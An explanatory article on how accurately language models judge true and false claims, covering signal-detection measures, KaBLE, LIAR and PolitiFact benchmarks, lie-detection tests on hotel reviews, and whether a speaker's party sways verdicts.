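# How well language models tell true claims from false ones, and whether identity sways their verdicts

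## What it means for a language model to tell true from false

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and many people ask them whether a claim is true, such as a politician's figure, a health tip or a rumour on social media. Researchers have measured how often the models' verdicts are right and how readily a model accepts false information it is given. They have also tested whether the verdict changes when the claim comes from, or is about, a Democrat, a Republican or a member of some other social group.

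Published results on how well language models tell true claims from false ones range from over 90% accuracy to near failure. Much of that spread comes from differences in the task, the answer key and the scoring method.

### How a model arrives at a verdict

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After a prompt that ends "Is the claim true or false? Answer:", it computes a probability for every token that could come next, including "True" and "False". The software then picks one, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token. Higher values make it more likely to pick an improbable one, so temperature can change the answer itself as well as its wording. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested three small models on trivia questions at seven temperatures.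 Llama-3-8B-Base fell from 59.2% correct at a temperature of 0.1 to 33.6% at 2.0.

When the prompt holds only the claim, the probabilities depend entirely on what the model learned in training, which covers nothing after a cutoff date. A prompt can also contain evidence, such as a news article, and many chatbots now search the web and add the results before the model answers. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared these conditions in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, using claims from PolitiFact, a US fact-checking website. The evidence they supplied was a set of summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, each ending with the site's verdict. A high score in that condition shows that a model can find the relevant summary in its prompt and use it, which is a different skill from knowing the answer from training.

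The format of the answer matters too. Many studies force a choice between "true" and "false". AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, collected such one-word verdicts and two finer measures. Where the software exposed token probabilities, they calculated

p = P(False) / [P(True) + P(False)],

which registers a move from 0.70 to 0.65 that a one-word verdict would hide. Elsewhere they asked for a whole number from 0 (certainly true) to 100 (certainly false). As a check, they told seven commercial models that an account had two earlier posts with a "false" rating. All seven moved towards "false" on the finer measure, yet the one-word verdicts of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash barely changed. A study that records only verdicts can miss an influence of this kind, and a study that records only ratings can report one that seldom changes a yes-or-no answer.

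Some tests let a model answer that it lacks enough information, but they differ in whether they treat this as an abstention or as a possible correct answer. DeVerna and colleagues added "Not Enough Information" to PolitiFact's six ratings as a way to abstain. PolitiFact never gives that rating, so it could never be correct, and they left it out of their averages. In FEVER, a dataset of 185,445 claims built from Wikipedia that *Sentimental LIAR* (2020) describes, the correct answer can be "Supported", "Refuted" or "Not Enough Info".

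### Where the right answers come from

Ground truth is the answer against which researchers score a verdict. For political claims they mostly borrow it from professional fact-checkers, and PolitiFact is the favourite because it has published ratings on a fixed scale since 2007. As Adair (2013) explains in *Principles of PolitiFact*, a writer researches the claim and recommends a rating, and a panel of at least three editors decides. The scale has six steps:

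| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| True | Accurate, with nothing significant missing |
| Mostly True | Accurate, but needs clarification or more information |
| Half True | Partly accurate, but omits important details or context |
| Mostly False | Has an element of truth, but ignores critical facts |
| False | Not accurate |
| Pants on Fire | Not accurate, and ridiculous |

Until July 2011, the fourth step was called "Barely True". Readers complained that the name overemphasized "true", so Adair (2011) announced a new name in *A change in the meter* and left the definition unchanged.

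Many of the experiments on language models use LIAR, a dataset that Wang (2017) introduced in *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire*. It contains 12,836 short statements rated by PolitiFact, most of them from 2007 to 2016. Each comes with its rating, its setting, and the speaker's name, job, home state, party and tally of past ratings. Republicans made 5,687 of the statements and Democrats 4,150; another 2,185, many of them Facebook posts, have no party. Wang also checked the ratings by rereading a random sample of PolitiFact's reports. His agreement with them was 0.82 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

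That is good agreement, but PolitiFact rates statements by its own rules. Its editors use the information available when the speaker made the statement, read the statement in its full context, and put the burden of proof on the speaker. A model that sees only one sentence, perhaps fifteen years later, can disagree with the rating without being wrong about the facts. LIAR also includes ratings from PolitiFact's Flip-O-Meter, a separate scale for whether a politician has changed position. Wang merged its "full flop" into "false" and its "no flip" into "true", so a senator who changed her mind may appear in LIAR as having said something false. DeVerna and colleagues removed 298 Flip-O-Meter items from their own PolitiFact collection.

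Researchers also group the ratings differently. DeVerna and colleagues kept all six. AlDahoul and Zaki merged the top two into "true" and the bottom two into "false", and dropped the middle two, where the hardest cases lie. This choice can change scores a lot. In earlier work by Hoes and colleagues, which DeVerna and colleagues cite, GPT-3 got nearly 70% of PolitiFact claims right when the only options were true and false. On the six-point scale, it got between 10% and 47% right, depending on the rating.

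### Accuracy, discernment and the response criterion

Plain accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, can overstate how well a model tells true from false when most of the test claims have the same answer. If 62% of the claims are false, a program that always prints "false" scores 62%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of true claims the model gets right and the share of false claims it gets right, so the same program scores 50%.

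Macro F1 is the usual score when there are more than two labels. For each label, precision is how often the model is correct when it uses that label, and recall is the share of claims with that label that the model identifies. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores across labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. The always-false program gets an F1 of 0.77 for "false" and 0 for "true", so its macro F1 is 0.38. Macro F1 does not account for the order of the labels, so on the six-point scale "Mostly True" and "Pants on Fire" are equally wrong answers for a "True" claim.

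All of these scores mix two different failings. A model may be unable to separate true claims from false ones, or it may separate them fairly well but lean towards one answer. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example from another task, deciding whether a request calls for a software tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, but gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it most of the time.

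Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, pulls the two failings apart. Suppose that each claim yields some amount of evidence that it is false. Plotted on a line, the amounts for true claims and for false claims form two overlapping bell curves, and the model answers "false" whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Call it a hit when the model calls a false claim false, and a false alarm when it calls a true claim false. Then

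d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84. Discernment, d′, is the distance between the two curves. The response criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. A negative c means a readiness to answer "false", and a positive c means a reluctance.

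Take a model that checks claims by members of two groups, X and Y:

| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| False claims called false (hits) | 80% | 90% |
| True claims called false (false alarms) | 20% | 34% |
| Balanced accuracy | 80% | 78% |
| Discernment, d′ | 1.68 | 1.69 |
| Response criterion, c | 0 | −0.43 |

For group Y, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.34) is −0.41. Their difference, d′, is 1.69, and half their sum with the sign reversed, c, is −0.43. The model separates true from false equally well in both groups, but a truthful person in group Y has a 34% chance of a "false" verdict, compared with 20% in group X. An audit that compared only balanced accuracy would show a difference of two points.

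Some models lean strongly toward calling claims false. When AlDahoul and Zaki presented claims without any account information, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled 68–70% of the true claims false and reached balanced accuracies of 0.62 and 0.63. These figures imply that both models also caught more than 90% of the false claims.

The criterion c does not show why a model leans toward one answer. Dong and colleagues reworded their questions so that "No" meant what "Yes" had meant, and found that in four of 16 models most of the apparent caution was a preference for the word "No". In *Represented but misread* (2026), where models had to tell AI-written from human texts, the answer often depended on the order of the two options. A fixed habit of this sort affects both groups alike, so the relevant measure for questions of identity is the difference in c between groups. The sign of c also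 depends on which answer counts as a hit. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* counts true information judged true as the hit, which leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c.

Both formulas assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. Cacioli found unequal widths in all 42 combinations of model, dataset and temperature that he fitted, though he measured models' confidence in their own trivia answers, not their verdicts on claims. If verdicts behave similarly, moving the threshold alone will change the calculated d′ somewhat, so small differences in d′ deserve little weight. With ratings or token probabilities, researchers don't have to rely on a single threshold. They can compute the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen false claim gets a higher falsity score than a randomly chosen true one, and convert it with d′ = √2 · z(AUC).

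### Whose identity?

Studies of political or social bias in verdicts vary at least three things, one of which is the speaker, the person or account that makes the claim. AlDahoul and Zaki list earlier experiments in which a speaker's nationality, gender or party changed models' judgements of identical content.

Another is the subject, the person or group that the claim is about. LIAR includes a statement that newly elected Republican senators had signed a pledge to abolish food stamps in 2015. The speaker is "Facebook posts", the subject is the Republican Party, and PolitiFact rated it Pants on Fire. (LIAR's own "subject" column instead gives the topic, such as taxes or health care.) Politicians often talk about their opponents, so in real political speech the speaker is often a Republican when the subject is a Democrat. A model biased against Republican speakers and a model biased against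 criticism of Democrats would then reject many of the same claims. Only an experiment that varies the speaker or the subject while holding the other fixed can distinguish the two biases.

The third identity is one introduced in the conversation, either assigned to the model or stated by the user. A prompt may tell the model to answer as a Republican, and Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, cite studies in which models with an assigned party reproduced its moral positions and policy stances. If the verdict changes under such a prompt, the model may only be imitating a Republican as instructed. If it changes when users mention their own party, that points to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the person they are talking to. Such a change does not show how the model treats claims made by Republicans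 or Democrats.

### Why an unbiased judge can reject one party's claims more often

For an experiment on party labels, Jeoung and colleagues used the LIAR statements by Republicans and Democrats that were rated "true" or "false", leaving out the other four ratings. Of the 2,107 Republican statements, 1,299 (62%) were false, compared with 633 of the 1,440 Democratic ones (44%). A perfect judge who never saw a party label would therefore reject Republican claims more often, by 18 percentage points. An imperfect judge who rejected 80% of false claims (hits) and 20% of true ones (false alarms) for both parties would reject 57% of Republican claims and 46% of Democratic ones. Both gaps come from the difference in base rates, not from any reaction to party. To rule out this effect, researchers must compare hit and false-alarm rates within each party, or show the model the same claim under different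 names.

A judge who saw the labels could use them to become more accurate. If π is the share of false claims, the threshold that yields the most correct answers is c = ln[(1 − π)/π] / d′. With a d′ of 1.68, this is about −0.28 for the Republican statements and +0.14 for the Democratic ones, which is almost exactly the gap between groups X and Y above. A shifted criterion can therefore reflect a statistical regularity in the test set rather than hostility. This is still a poor defence of the shift, because it makes every Republican in the sample who told the truth more likely to be disbelieved, and the regularity may not hold outside the sample.

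PolitiFact selects statements it considers newsworthy and significant, and favours those that would make an ordinary person wonder whether they are true. Holan (2018), in *PolitiFact is not biased*, adds that the site tends to check more statements from a person or party that has made a series of inaccurate ones. The 62% and the 44% therefore describe the statements journalists chose to check, after researchers had discarded four of the six ratings, and do not measure either party's honesty.

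### The noise floor

Minimal pairs, prompts that are identical except for one detail such as the speaker's party, remove the base-rate problem, because the claim stays the same. Researchers often report the flip rate, the share of claims whose verdict differs between the two versions. But verdicts also flip when nothing has changed. Suppose a model answers "false" to a certain claim 90% of the time. Two runs of the same prompt disagree if the first gives "false" and the second "true", or the reverse:

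0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

If a model gives one verdict on a claim 90% of the time and the opposite verdict otherwise, two runs will disagree 18% of the time by chance. This flip rate is 50% for a claim on which the model splits evenly, and about 2% for one on which it gives the same verdict 99% of the time. AlDahoul and Zaki happened to submit the same verdict prompts to their Claude models twice, and 3–4% of the verdicts flipped. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of this randomness, but a model may still react to trivial changes in wording. AlDahoul and Zaki therefore also varied details irrelevant to a claim's truth, such as the poster's star sign, and compared the effect of the poster's job with the effect of those details.

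The direction of the flips helps to separate random noise from the influence of a party label. With 1,000 claims like the one in the example, about 180 verdicts would flip between identical runs, roughly half of them each way, and the net change would stay within 26 claims, or 2.6 percentage points, about 95% of the time. A label that made the model more likely to reject claims would push most of the extra flips towards "false". A flip rate of 18% can therefore be due to chance alone, while a flip rate of 4% would be strong evidence that the label matters if nearly every flip went the same way.

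## Tests with plain factual statements

The simplest test is to give a model a short, undisputed statement and ask whether it is true. In November 2025, Suzgun, Zou and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, published such a study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They put 13,000 questions from a test set called KaBLE ("Knowledge and Belief Evaluation") to 24 models.

### Older and newer models on the same facts

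KaBLE starts from 1,000 statements, 500 true and 500 false. The false statements are versions of the facts with some detail changed, according to *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study that covered 15 models. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) reuses the statements and shows a model's response to a false one, that the First Crusade set out to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. Each statement appears in 13 kinds of question, for a total of 13,000 questions. Some ask whether the statement is true, and others ask what somebody believes or knows. The model chooses "Yes", "No" or "Undeterminable".

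The study classes models as older if they came out before GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, and as newer otherwise. Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT…* lists o3-mini, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek R1 among the newer models, but all three date from early 2025 and are no longer new. The first two rows below are averages from the publisher's press release, Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025). The last two are calculated from those averages using the formulas for discernment and the response criterion.

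| | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| True statements judged correctly | 84.8% | 91.1% |
| False statements judged correctly | 71.5% | 91.5% |
| Discernment, d′ | 1.60 | 2.72 |
| Response criterion, c | +0.23 | −0.01 |

For the older models, the hit rate is 0.715 and the false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.848 = 0.152. The corresponding z-values are 0.57 and −1.03, which give a d′ of 1.60 and a c of +0.23. This c value indicates a moderate leaning towards "true", which the newer models don't show.

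Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on false statements but only 6 on true ones. Some of the 20 points came from the change in leaning. With the same discernment but a neutral threshold, the older models would have judged about 79% of each kind correctly, which is 7 points better than they did on false statements and 6 points worse on true ones. Better discernment accounts for the other 13 points on false statements and all of the improvement on true ones.

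This calculation is only illustrative, because it treats each group as a single model. Suppose one model gets 99% of both true and false statements right and another gets 83%. Their d′ values are 4.65 and 1.91, with a mean of 3.28, but their pooled accuracy of 91% gives a d′ of 2.68. A pooled criterion near zero could likewise result from mixing models that lean towards "true" with models that lean towards "false". In the 2024 version, Suzgun and colleagues counted both "No" and "Undeterminable" as correct answers to a false statement. If the journal version kept that rule, the criterion measures how readily a model says "Yes" and doesn't distinguish "No" from "Undeterminable".

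Other evidence points to the same weakness in older models. *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025) tested models on true sentences and on copies with one altered detail, such as a birthplace changed from Scotland to Ireland. GPT-4 Turbo caught only 23% of the false sentences when it answered directly and 58% when it reasoned step by step first. In both conditions, about 85% of the sentences it flagged were false, so it had some ability to tell true sentences from false ones but seldom called anything false.

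The wording of the question can have the opposite effect. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), models tended to answer English yes/no questions with "no", whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. KaBLE's verification questions take the form "Is it true that…?", so "no" means false. If the older models also tended to answer "no", their underlying tendency to accept false statements was stronger than the +0.23 suggests.

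### Correcting a belief and acknowledging it

The study's second finding is about questions of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes whether or not X is true. According to Nature Asia, the newer models were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one, and the older models 38.6% less likely. When the belief was someone else's ("Mary believes that…"), accuracy fell by only 1.6% in newer models and 15.5% in older ones.

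Zou gives an example in Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). A user tells ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction he believes they use. The correct answer is 10%, but the chatbot explains that the idea is a myth, which would be a good reply if the user had asked about brains rather than his own belief. A doctor or lawyer trying to establish what a client thinks has to record false beliefs as well as true ones. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a management researcher quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, wants systems to register the belief first and check the fact afterwards.

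Nguyen and Salim looked for the cause in ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. When they varied the verb, the gap between true and false beliefs was 28 percentage points for "believe", 49 for "am certain" and 50 for "vaguely remember". For "seriously doubt", the gap reversed to −14. They then had another model classify 9,000 chains of reasoning. In 43% of them, the tested model had checked the underlying fact without being asked. On false beliefs, these chains led to the right answer 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest.

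That comparison alone doesn't prove that fact-checking causes the errors, since some statements may lead to both. So Nguyen and Salim also changed the instructions. Across four verbs of belief, the models acknowledged 48% of false beliefs with the ordinary prompt, 81% when told that their job was not fact-checking, and 37% when required to fact-check. The models could mostly do the task, but they had been checking facts instead.

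A model can treat false beliefs differently from true ones only if it has told them apart to some extent, so the belief results don't show ignorance of the facts. Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B acknowledged 94% of true beliefs and 33% of false ones, yet it judged about 90% of the statements correctly when asked whether they were true. Llama 3.3 70B had almost the same factual accuracy, 91%, but acknowledged 93% of the false beliefs, 60 points more than Qwen.

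### Judging whether somebody is lying

Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025) report much less flattering results in *Reasoning Isn't Enough*. They gave eight models 200 hotel reviews, half honest and half deceptive, and asked whether each writer was lying. They used three versions of the prompt, for a total of 4,800 judgements. The neutral prompt only asked for a verdict, the second said that the text might be deceptive, and the third said that exactly half of the texts were.

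Truth-bias here is measured as the share of all reviews that a model calls truthful. Since half were truthful, any share above 50% is a bias. The table averages the results over the three prompts. The last two columns are again calculated from the formulas, counting a lie as a hit when the model calls it a lie. "Reasoning" models are those that companies train to work through a problem in steps before answering.

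| Model | Type | Truth-bias | Honest reviews judged correctly | Deceptive reviews judged correctly | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Reasoning | 55% | 74% | 65% | 1.0 | +0.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Reasoning | 45% | 59% | 69% | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Reasoning | 79% | 85% | 28% | 0.5 | +0.8 |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 89% | 93% | 16% | 0.5 | +1.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | Non-reasoning | 91% | 98% | 16% | 1.1 | +1.5 |
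| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Non-reasoning | 67% | 76% | 42% | 0.5 | +0.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Non-reasoning | 55% | 58% | 47% | 0.1 | +0.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Non-reasoning | 42% | 44% | 60% | 0.1 | −0.2 |

Barkett and colleagues conclude that reasoning models have less truth-bias, 59% on average against 71%, but the evidence for this in their task is weak. The comparison covers three pairs of models, each pair from one company, and leaves out o4-mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo. With all eight models included, the reasoning models have the higher average, 67% against 64%. Even within the pairs, the lower average comes from the OpenAI and Anthropic models. DeepSeek's reasoning model called more reviews truthful than its non-reasoning one under every prompt.

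GPT-4.1, o4-mini and R1 had the largest gaps in accuracy between honest and deceptive reviews. GPT-4.1 correctly identified 98% of the honest reviews but only 16% of the deceptive ones. Its discernment (d′) was about the same as o3's, although o3 identified four times as many deceptive reviews. The two models differed mainly in their threshold for calling a review deceptive (c). The d′ for GPT-4.1 is imprecise because the model rejected so few honest reviews, but the difference in c is far too large to be due to sampling error.

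Barkett and colleagues call this lopsided pattern sycophantic. But the prompts contained no user opinion to agree with, so a strong leaning towards "truthful" is a better description. The leaning also depended on the prompt's wording. Claude 3.7 Sonnet called 67% of the reviews truthful under the neutral prompt and 29% when the prompt mentioned that the text might be deceptive. Telling o4-mini that half the reviews were deceptive raised the share of lies it caught from 8% or less to 32%.

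People also tend to believe what they read. In earlier research that Barkett and colleagues use as a benchmark, human judges called 64% of messages truthful under a neutral prompt and 59% when they knew that half were lies. The three paired reasoning models averaged 72% and 57%, higher than people in the first condition and slightly lower in the second. The comparison is loose because the earlier research drew on additional collections of texts. The human judges' accuracy was 53% and 50%, close to guessing.

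That is no surprise, because no encyclopedia can settle whether a reviewer who calls the room spotless and the staff charming is honest. The only evidence is in the style and the choice of details, and psychologists have found such cues to be faint and unreliable. A review's accuracy doesn't establish its honesty either, since a sincere guest may get the name of the street wrong and a paid reviewer who never stayed at the hotel may get it right. A model can therefore score 60% on the reviews and 90% on KaBLE without being inconsistent, and the lower score doesn't measure how well it checks facts.

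### Whether plain statements still separate models

In the closest recent test, from August 2026, Nguyen and Salim also asked their ten models whether the KaBLE statements were true. Accuracy ranged from 61% for Llama 3.2 3B to 91% for Llama 3.3 70B (3B means 3 billion adjustable values). Gemma 3 scored 63% at 4B, 77% at 12B and 81% at 27B, while the newer Qwen 3.5 already reached 80% at 4B. Accuracy on plain statements therefore still differs between small and large models, and between families of small models. It differs much less near the top, where the best three models scored within three points of each other.

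Nguyen and Salim tested no closed models such as GPT or Claude. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) provide indirect evidence, from November 2026, about such models. They gave 18 current models 544 elementary questions in groups of four close variants. Most of the questions involved images, and only 12 were about whether something happened or exists. The five best models got 96–98% of single answers right, but they answered all four variants correctly four times each in 80–92% of the groups. If the same is true of true/false statements, repeating and rewording them would show differences between leading models that testing each statement once would miss.

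Models' scores differ more when the statements are harder and each question combines more of them. For *Encyclo-K*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) took 21,525 statements from university textbooks and had DeepSeek-R1 write a false counterpart for nearly every one. Each question shows eight to ten statements and asks which combination is correct. GPT-5.1 scored highest of more than 50 models, at 62%, and the weakest scored about 10%. These scores look low partly because one misjudged statement can make the whole answer wrong. A model that judged about 95% of individual statements correctly would get all nine right in a nine-statement question 63% of the time. The real questions offer four to eight options and allow some elimination, so GPT-5.1's accuracy per statement can't be calculated from its score. The statements are also long, averaging 334 tokens, and DeepSeek-R1 was told to make the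 false ones deceptive.

Models from late 2025 may also err in a different direction from the older ones in KaBLE. In *LiveFact* (2026), which uses news items instead of textbook facts, GPT-5.2 labelled 83% of 1,390 fake items "fake", 11% "ambiguous" and only three items "real". The 2024 KaBLE rule counts "Undeterminable" as a correct answer for a false statement. Counting the "ambiguous" answers the same way would raise GPT-5.2's score to 94%.

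*When Machines Get It Wrong* (Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel, 2026) seems to contradict the high scores. It tested 178 people in Spain and unspecified versions of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini on 28 statements about autism, and reports error rates of 36% for the people and 45% for the models. The paper's figures for each statement don't support the 36%. On average, people agreed with 22% of the myths and failed to agree with 27% of the facts, so their overall error rate was about 24%. The models' figure rests on percentages of agreement that the paper also treats as error rates, so it can't be used to rank models against people.

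### The limits of settled statements

KaBLE's statements are short and were known to be true or false long before the models' training ended. Most of the true ones probably appear many times in the training data, in various wordings. A correct verdict may therefore be recall, and it is weak evidence of how a model would judge last week's news, a statistic quoted out of context or a half-true claim. Encyclo-K shuffles its statements into new combinations, which prevents a model from memorising whole questions, but the facts still come from published textbooks.

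A model doesn't need to recall the facts to reject a statement that sounds wrong. Buddhist rule over the Holy Land, for example, is implausible to anyone with a rough idea of the Crusades. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), researchers tried to separate what sounds true from what is true. They showed models examples with obvious answers, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", and then tested them on common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. As training went on, performance jumped back and forth instead of improving steadily. When the true statements in a test also sound true and the false ones sound false, a high score could come from knowing the facts or from judging what sounds true.

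The phrasing of a statement can also reveal whether it is true. If a test consists of popular myths and their corrections, the myths assert something ("The Great Wall is visible from the Moon") and the corrections mostly deny it. A program that answered "true" whenever it found the word "not" would then do well without knowing the facts. The remedy is to include false statements that are also phrased as denials. These can be hard to write because, as the instructions in *Judging by the Cover* (2026) warn, denying a myth usually produces a true sentence.

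The even split between true and false statements also makes the models look more useful than they are. Suppose a model with the average accuracy of the newer models tested on KaBLE checks a reference article in which one statement in 20 is false. Out of 1,000 statements, it would correctly flag 46 of the 50 false ones but also flag 85 of the 950 true ones. About two-thirds of its "false" verdicts would be wrong.

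Finally, a plain statement has no speaker, and most of the topics in these tests are not political. When KaBLE does name somebody, as in "Mary believes that…", the name doesn't indicate a party or other allegiance. A model could be highly accurate on such statements whether or not it has a strong political bias.

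## Tests on claims already rated by fact-checkers

Politicians' statements and viral posts are harder to judge than the settled facts in KaBLE, because many are partly true or depend on a date, a statistic or missing context. Professional fact-checkers have rated tens of thousands of these statements and posts.

### Six ratings and no evidence

In a November 2025 study, DeVerna and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on 6,137 PolitiFact claims from 2007 to 2024. Each prompt gave the claim, the name of whoever made it and the definitions of PolitiFact's six ratings. The model chose a rating or answered "Not enough information". In a second condition, the prompt also contained summaries of PolitiFact articles. The table gives macro F1 scores for ten of the models and settings.

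| Model | Claim only | With six summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash with web search | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o mini with web search | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o with web search | 0.76 | 0.92 |

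Picking one of the six ratings at random would score about 0.16 on this mix of claims. The smallest Llama model did no better than that, and GPT-4o did only somewhat better. PolitiFact rated 1,931 of the claims "False", so a program that always gave that answer would have an accuracy of 31%. GPT-4o's accuracy was 27% and DeepSeek-V3's was 26%. Among the models in the table without web search, only o1, at 42%, was clearly more accurate than that program.

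Some of the misses are abstentions, because a claim the model abstained on still counts as a miss for its true rating. Frequent abstention would produce a gap like the one between GPT-4o's precision (0.41) and its recall (0.25). In the multilingual tests described below, GPT-4o gave no definite verdict on 43% of claims in one study and more than 60% in the other.

Larger models usually scored higher, but Gemini 2.0 Pro reached only 0.25, less than the smaller Flash. The best standard models of the four companies were within 0.12 of one another. Among the reasoning models, o1 scored 0.12 higher than GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.06 higher than V3, and o3-mini scored 0.01 higher than GPT-4o, while Google's reasoning version of Flash scored 0.03 lower than the standard one. Small gains would make sense if the models mainly lacked information, because reasoning cannot supply a figure such as a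 state's unemployment rate in March 2011.

### Searching the web and retrieving fact-checks

DeVerna and colleagues found that web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.35, but lowered the scores of both Gemini models by about 0.05. They summarize these opposite results as moderate gains. One Gemini model gave links in only 14 of its 6,137 answers and the other in none, so their searches may seldom have found anything useful. GPT-4o linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim in 46% of its answers, so much of its improvement may have come from looking up the published rating.

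The summaries had an even larger effect, raising macro F1 by 233% on average across models and settings. For each claim, the researchers' software searched a database of 24,451 summarised PolitiFact articles and put the three, six or nine closest matches in the prompt. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that leading models can match good evidence to the right rating, and that access to the right information is what limits them.

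The experiment cannot establish the first part of that conclusion, because every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The matching summary was among the six retrieved for 98% of the claims, so a program that recognised it and copied the verdict would have been right 98% of the time. GPT-4o was right 86% of the time. It seldom chose a wrong rating (its precision was 0.97) and fell short mostly by abstaining. GPT-4o with web search correctly rated only 64% of the "Pants on Fire" claims, apparently because it answered "False" instead, compared with 93–98% of the claims with each of the other five ratings. Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.38 even with the answer in its prompt, so very small models can't be relied on to find and copy a verdict.

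Deleting the verdict from the end of each summary would not fully solve the problem, because GPT-3.5 wrote the summaries from a prompt that contained the verdict and an instruction to focus on the article's main conclusion. A proper test of judgement would supply the budget tables, transcripts and news reports that a fact-checker starts from, but no fact-checks.

Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims*, came closer to this. They tested four Llama 3 models on 17,856 PolitiFact claims, leaving out social media posts. For each claim they supplied the top ten web search results, excluding well-known US fact-checking sites and any snippet with a word such as "PolitiFact" or "debunk". This evidence raised the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 36% to 41% with five labels, and from 71% to 73% with two. In DeVerna and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o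 gained 59 points from summaries that contained the published verdict. The studies used different models, and unsorted search snippets are poor evidence, so well-chosen evidence without a verdict might help more. But the contrast suggests that the verdict accounts for much of GPT-4o's gain.

Retrieving a verdict is still useful, though only for claims that someone has already checked. False claims recur for years, and when a chatbot recognises an old one and reports PolitiFact's rating with a link, readers can check the answer.

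DeVerna and colleagues also examined the political leaning of the websites that the two GPT search models cited. They used a score that runs from −1, for a site whose links only Democrats shared on Twitter, to +1, for one whose links only Republicans shared. The most common value was −0.3, which is PolitiFact's score. The models tended to cite reliable sites that Democrats shared more, even with PolitiFact removed. The score describes a site's audience, not its content. Democrats may share more links to the Associated Press even if its reports are not slanted. The researchers also did not test whether a different mix of sources would have changed the verdicts, so the result is not evidence that the verdicts favour one party.

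### How much the number of labels matters

Sahitaj and colleagues scored the same claims with five, three and two labels. To get five, they merged "Pants on Fire" into "False". For three, they also combined the two ratings at each end of the scale and kept "Half True" as the middle label. For two, they counted "Half True" as true. The table shows accuracy without web evidence. "Guessing" means choosing labels at random in proportion to how common they are.

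| | Five labels | Three labels | Two labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 21% | 37% | 50% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 27% | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 47% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36% | 54% | 68% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36% | 56% | 71% |

Going from five labels to two raised the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B by 35 points, but it raised the accuracy of guessing by 29. To allow for this, take the model's lead over guessing as a share of the largest possible lead. With five labels, this is

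(0.357 − 0.213) / (1 − 0.213) = 0.18.

On a scale where guessing earns 0 and a perfect result earns 1, the model scores 0.29 with three labels and 0.41 with two. Finer labels therefore lower its score even after adjusting for luck, because it often picks a rating on the correct side of the scale and gets no credit for it. But the choice of labels explains only part of its poor results, since it scores below 0.5 even with two labels.

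DeVerna and colleagues didn't report two-label scores, so it's unclear exactly how far GPT-4o's 27% would rise with two labels. Hoes and colleagues' work on GPT-3 suggests the rise could be large. DeVerna and colleagues report that Quelle and Bovet (2023), in *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models*, got scores from 0% to 86% on the six-point scale, depending on the rating, even with Google search.

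Where researchers draw the line between true and false matters as well. Sahitaj and colleagues drew it between "Half True" and "Mostly False", so the hardest cases fell on both sides of it. AlDahoul and Zaki excluded claims with either rating, and the commercial models they tested in October 2026 still reached balanced accuracies of only 0.62 to 0.79.

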